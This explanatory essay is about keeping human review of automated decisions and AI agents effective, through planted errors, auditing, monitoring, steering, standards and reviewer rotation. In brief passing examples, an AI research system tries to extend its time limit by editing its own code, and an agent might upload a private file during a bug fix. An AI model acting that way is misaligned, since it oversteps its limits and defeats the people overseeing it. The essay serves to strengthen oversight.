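Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the program's. Suppose a loan officer does this for 200 applications and agrees with the program on 160 of them. After seeing its answers, she changes her mind on 36 of the other 40. Her final agreement is 98%, but the bank now knows that her initial decisions matched the program's only 80% of the time. If it recorded only the 98%, it couldn't tell how often she had reached the same decision independently and how often she had changed hers to match.

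The bank still doesn't know whether her 36 changes were improvements, because the program may have detected something she missed. High agreement beforehand can also mislead, because people and machines can make the same mistakes. The trainee doctors often misread heart tracings the same way the computer did, even when they hadn't seen its reading.

The method also takes as long as doing the work without a machine, so an office would probably use it on only a sample of cases. It works better for loans or X-rays, where a person can reach a conclusion from the file, than for the 300th command in an agent's plan.

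### Planted errors

The most direct test is to plant an error and see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags an item as suspicious, the machine immediately shows whether it was planted.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

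Planted images also help because people overlook rare targets. At this airport, 2.9% of X-ray images contained a planted threat, so screeners saw threats far more often than they would have from real smugglers alone.

But Buser and colleagues found that screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a screener who scores 90% wouldn't necessarily stop 90% of real threats. In an earlier study they cite, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same pictures too often. The method also tests only for errors that someone thought of planting.

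Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many planted errors. About 100 per airport screener were enough for a first indication of who was better, as long as the images were not too easy. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the airport would have needed an average of 214 per screener. If errors were planted at the airport's rate, a loan officer who decides 2,000 cases a year would see 58 of them annually and need almost four years to reach 214.

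Measuring a whole team is easier than measuring one reviewer. If a company plants 200 dangerous commands among its reviewers' requests, a team that catches 17% of them would find about 34, and a team that catches 5% would find about 10. That difference would be easy to see, though it was invisible in the override rate. Anthropic's experiment worked this way, with one planted command per tester, so it provides a lot of information about the group but almost no information about any individual.

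### Checking before, during and after

An AI agent makes many small choices between receiving a goal and delivering a result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes three ways to oversee these choices. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing how well agents could analyse data.

**Post-hoc auditing** means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, and its results fell within the permitted range. But when the scientists checked its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. Anyone who checked only the result would have accepted the analysis, though a different fly could have given a badly wrong answer.

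Such checking is slow. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log, when asked which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. Auditors may also check the wrong thing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. If an agent uploaded a private file while fixing a bug, for example, a reviewer who read only the corrected code wouldn't know.

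**Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent while it works, so that a person can stop it before a mistake spreads. Nobody can read everything an agent writes at that speed, so Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few important signs. One of the biologists used a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The legs should move alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks normal.

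**Steering** means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The biologists disagreed about how much to specify. The agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions in one small experiment, but detailed instructions cost more to run and could give it most of the solution. The agent also must not be able to change its limits. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, the system sometimes ran out of time and tried to extend its time limit by editing its code instead of speeding up its experiments.

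These examples come mainly from one laboratory whose staff were looking for agents' mistakes, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so their similar recommendations are not independent.

### Standards, expiry dates and outside reviewers

A written standard lets people compare a change with the original practice instead of last year's. The standard must be more specific than "a person decides." The school whose handbook requires teachers to grade essays could add that a teacher must read each essay before seeing the program's grade, and that teachers should catch at least nine in ten planted mistakes. An outsider could then check whether the school still met its own standard.

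Someone also has to enforce a written standard. The space shuttle's design specifications prohibited foam strikes, but this did not stop NASA from gradually accepting them. The specifications did make that drift easy for the Columbia inquiry to demonstrate afterwards.

Yan's experiment partly tested fixed rules, with disappointing results. People who had written rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved every action. One reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention, though a "never" rule on spending would also have blocked a taxi the user wanted. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random but later recruited only for the rules group, so differences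 between the participants may explain some of the gap.

If an automated system has an expiry date, its supporters have to argue for it again to keep it. Nobody seems to have tested this on delegated decisions, so the evidence has to come from other laws. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them repeatedly. But one deadline fell in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that collection. The deadline forced legislators to vote on the problem, though it took a leak to uncover it.

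Expiry dates are also of little use once the alternative to the software has gone. If councillors in the town that loses one of its 20 housing officers each year had to vote every four years on renewing the software, they would vote with 16, 12, 8, 4 and finally no officers left, and would have no real choice in the last vote.

An independent reviewer could examine all the changes made since the start together, which nobody does when each manager approves only the next step. Before an organisation adopts an agent, Passi and Singh want it to secure access to records and the right to an independent assessment, because the supplier may not want to cooperate after something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that whoever oversees a system should not benefit from approving its output. Both proposals make sense given how NASA's safety staff depended on the agency they were supposed to check,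 but neither paper tests them.

Yu and colleagues propose a less laborious form of outside checking, in which a second person looks at long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. This check would produce many false alarms where most requests are harmless. If a careful reviewer rightly approves 97% of requests, the share that Claude Code users approved, she has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row (0.97^50).

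### Practice and rotation

Having staff regularly work without the program is meant to preserve the skill that reviewers need. As with airline pilots, this practice has to include the judgments the program normally makes as well as the manual tasks. It takes time, and people may make worse decisions while they are rusty. But an office could also use these sessions to measure how often its staff agree with the program before seeing its answer.

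Rotating reviewers deals with tiredness. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour may be too long for busy reviewers, since CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload performed worse after ten minutes. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

Rotating people for an hour can't undo habits formed over months, like those Yu and colleagues suspect. They suggest limiting how many of an agent's changes any one person reviews, but they haven't tested this, and a new reviewer may know the project less well. Rotation also can't fix a check that was weak to begin with. In the example of 10,000 actions, restoring everyone's early-session attention would raise the number of dangerous actions caught from 2.5 to 8.5, but reviewers would still approve more than 40 other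 dangerous ones.

### Fewer but weightier approvals

Asking people less often should leave them more attention for the decisions that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends making an action's consequences clearer, including whether the user can reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together.

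However, a third group in Yan's study got fewer requests and showed no sign of the extra care that this should bring. A model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 requests. That difference could easily be chance.

This doesn't settle the matter, because ten requests instead of 18 is a modest reduction in a session of about 11 minutes, and the participants' own money was not at risk. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. A better test, missing from Anthropic's study, would give programmers only a few serious requests a day. Whoever chooses those requests also takes over part of the decision authority.

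### When the checks become routine

All of these checks can become habits. NASA formally reviewed the O-rings before each launch and accepted the risk each time. Councillors can renew a contract without reading the report on it. A loan officer who has to record her own view first can type "approve" 200 times without considering each application.

Planted errors can help reveal when reviewers have stopped paying attention, because inattentive reviewers will usually miss them. But airport screeners sometimes recognise planted images by their artificial look. One airport replaced at least 10% of its planted images every year, and screeners' scores still rose towards the maximum. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90%, and continuing covert tests.

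Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which can weaken the test by giving screeners a reason to learn what planted images look like. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge reviewers' overall performance. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce both problems, and it needs far fewer planted errors.

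Organisations can't rely on reviewers to report that a check has stopped working. Yan's participants felt about equally in control with every system, including the one that let through the most unrequested actions. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to specify who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or order it to repeat the work. If a team's catch rate drops to 5% and nobody has that authority, the organisation can record the decline but do little about it.
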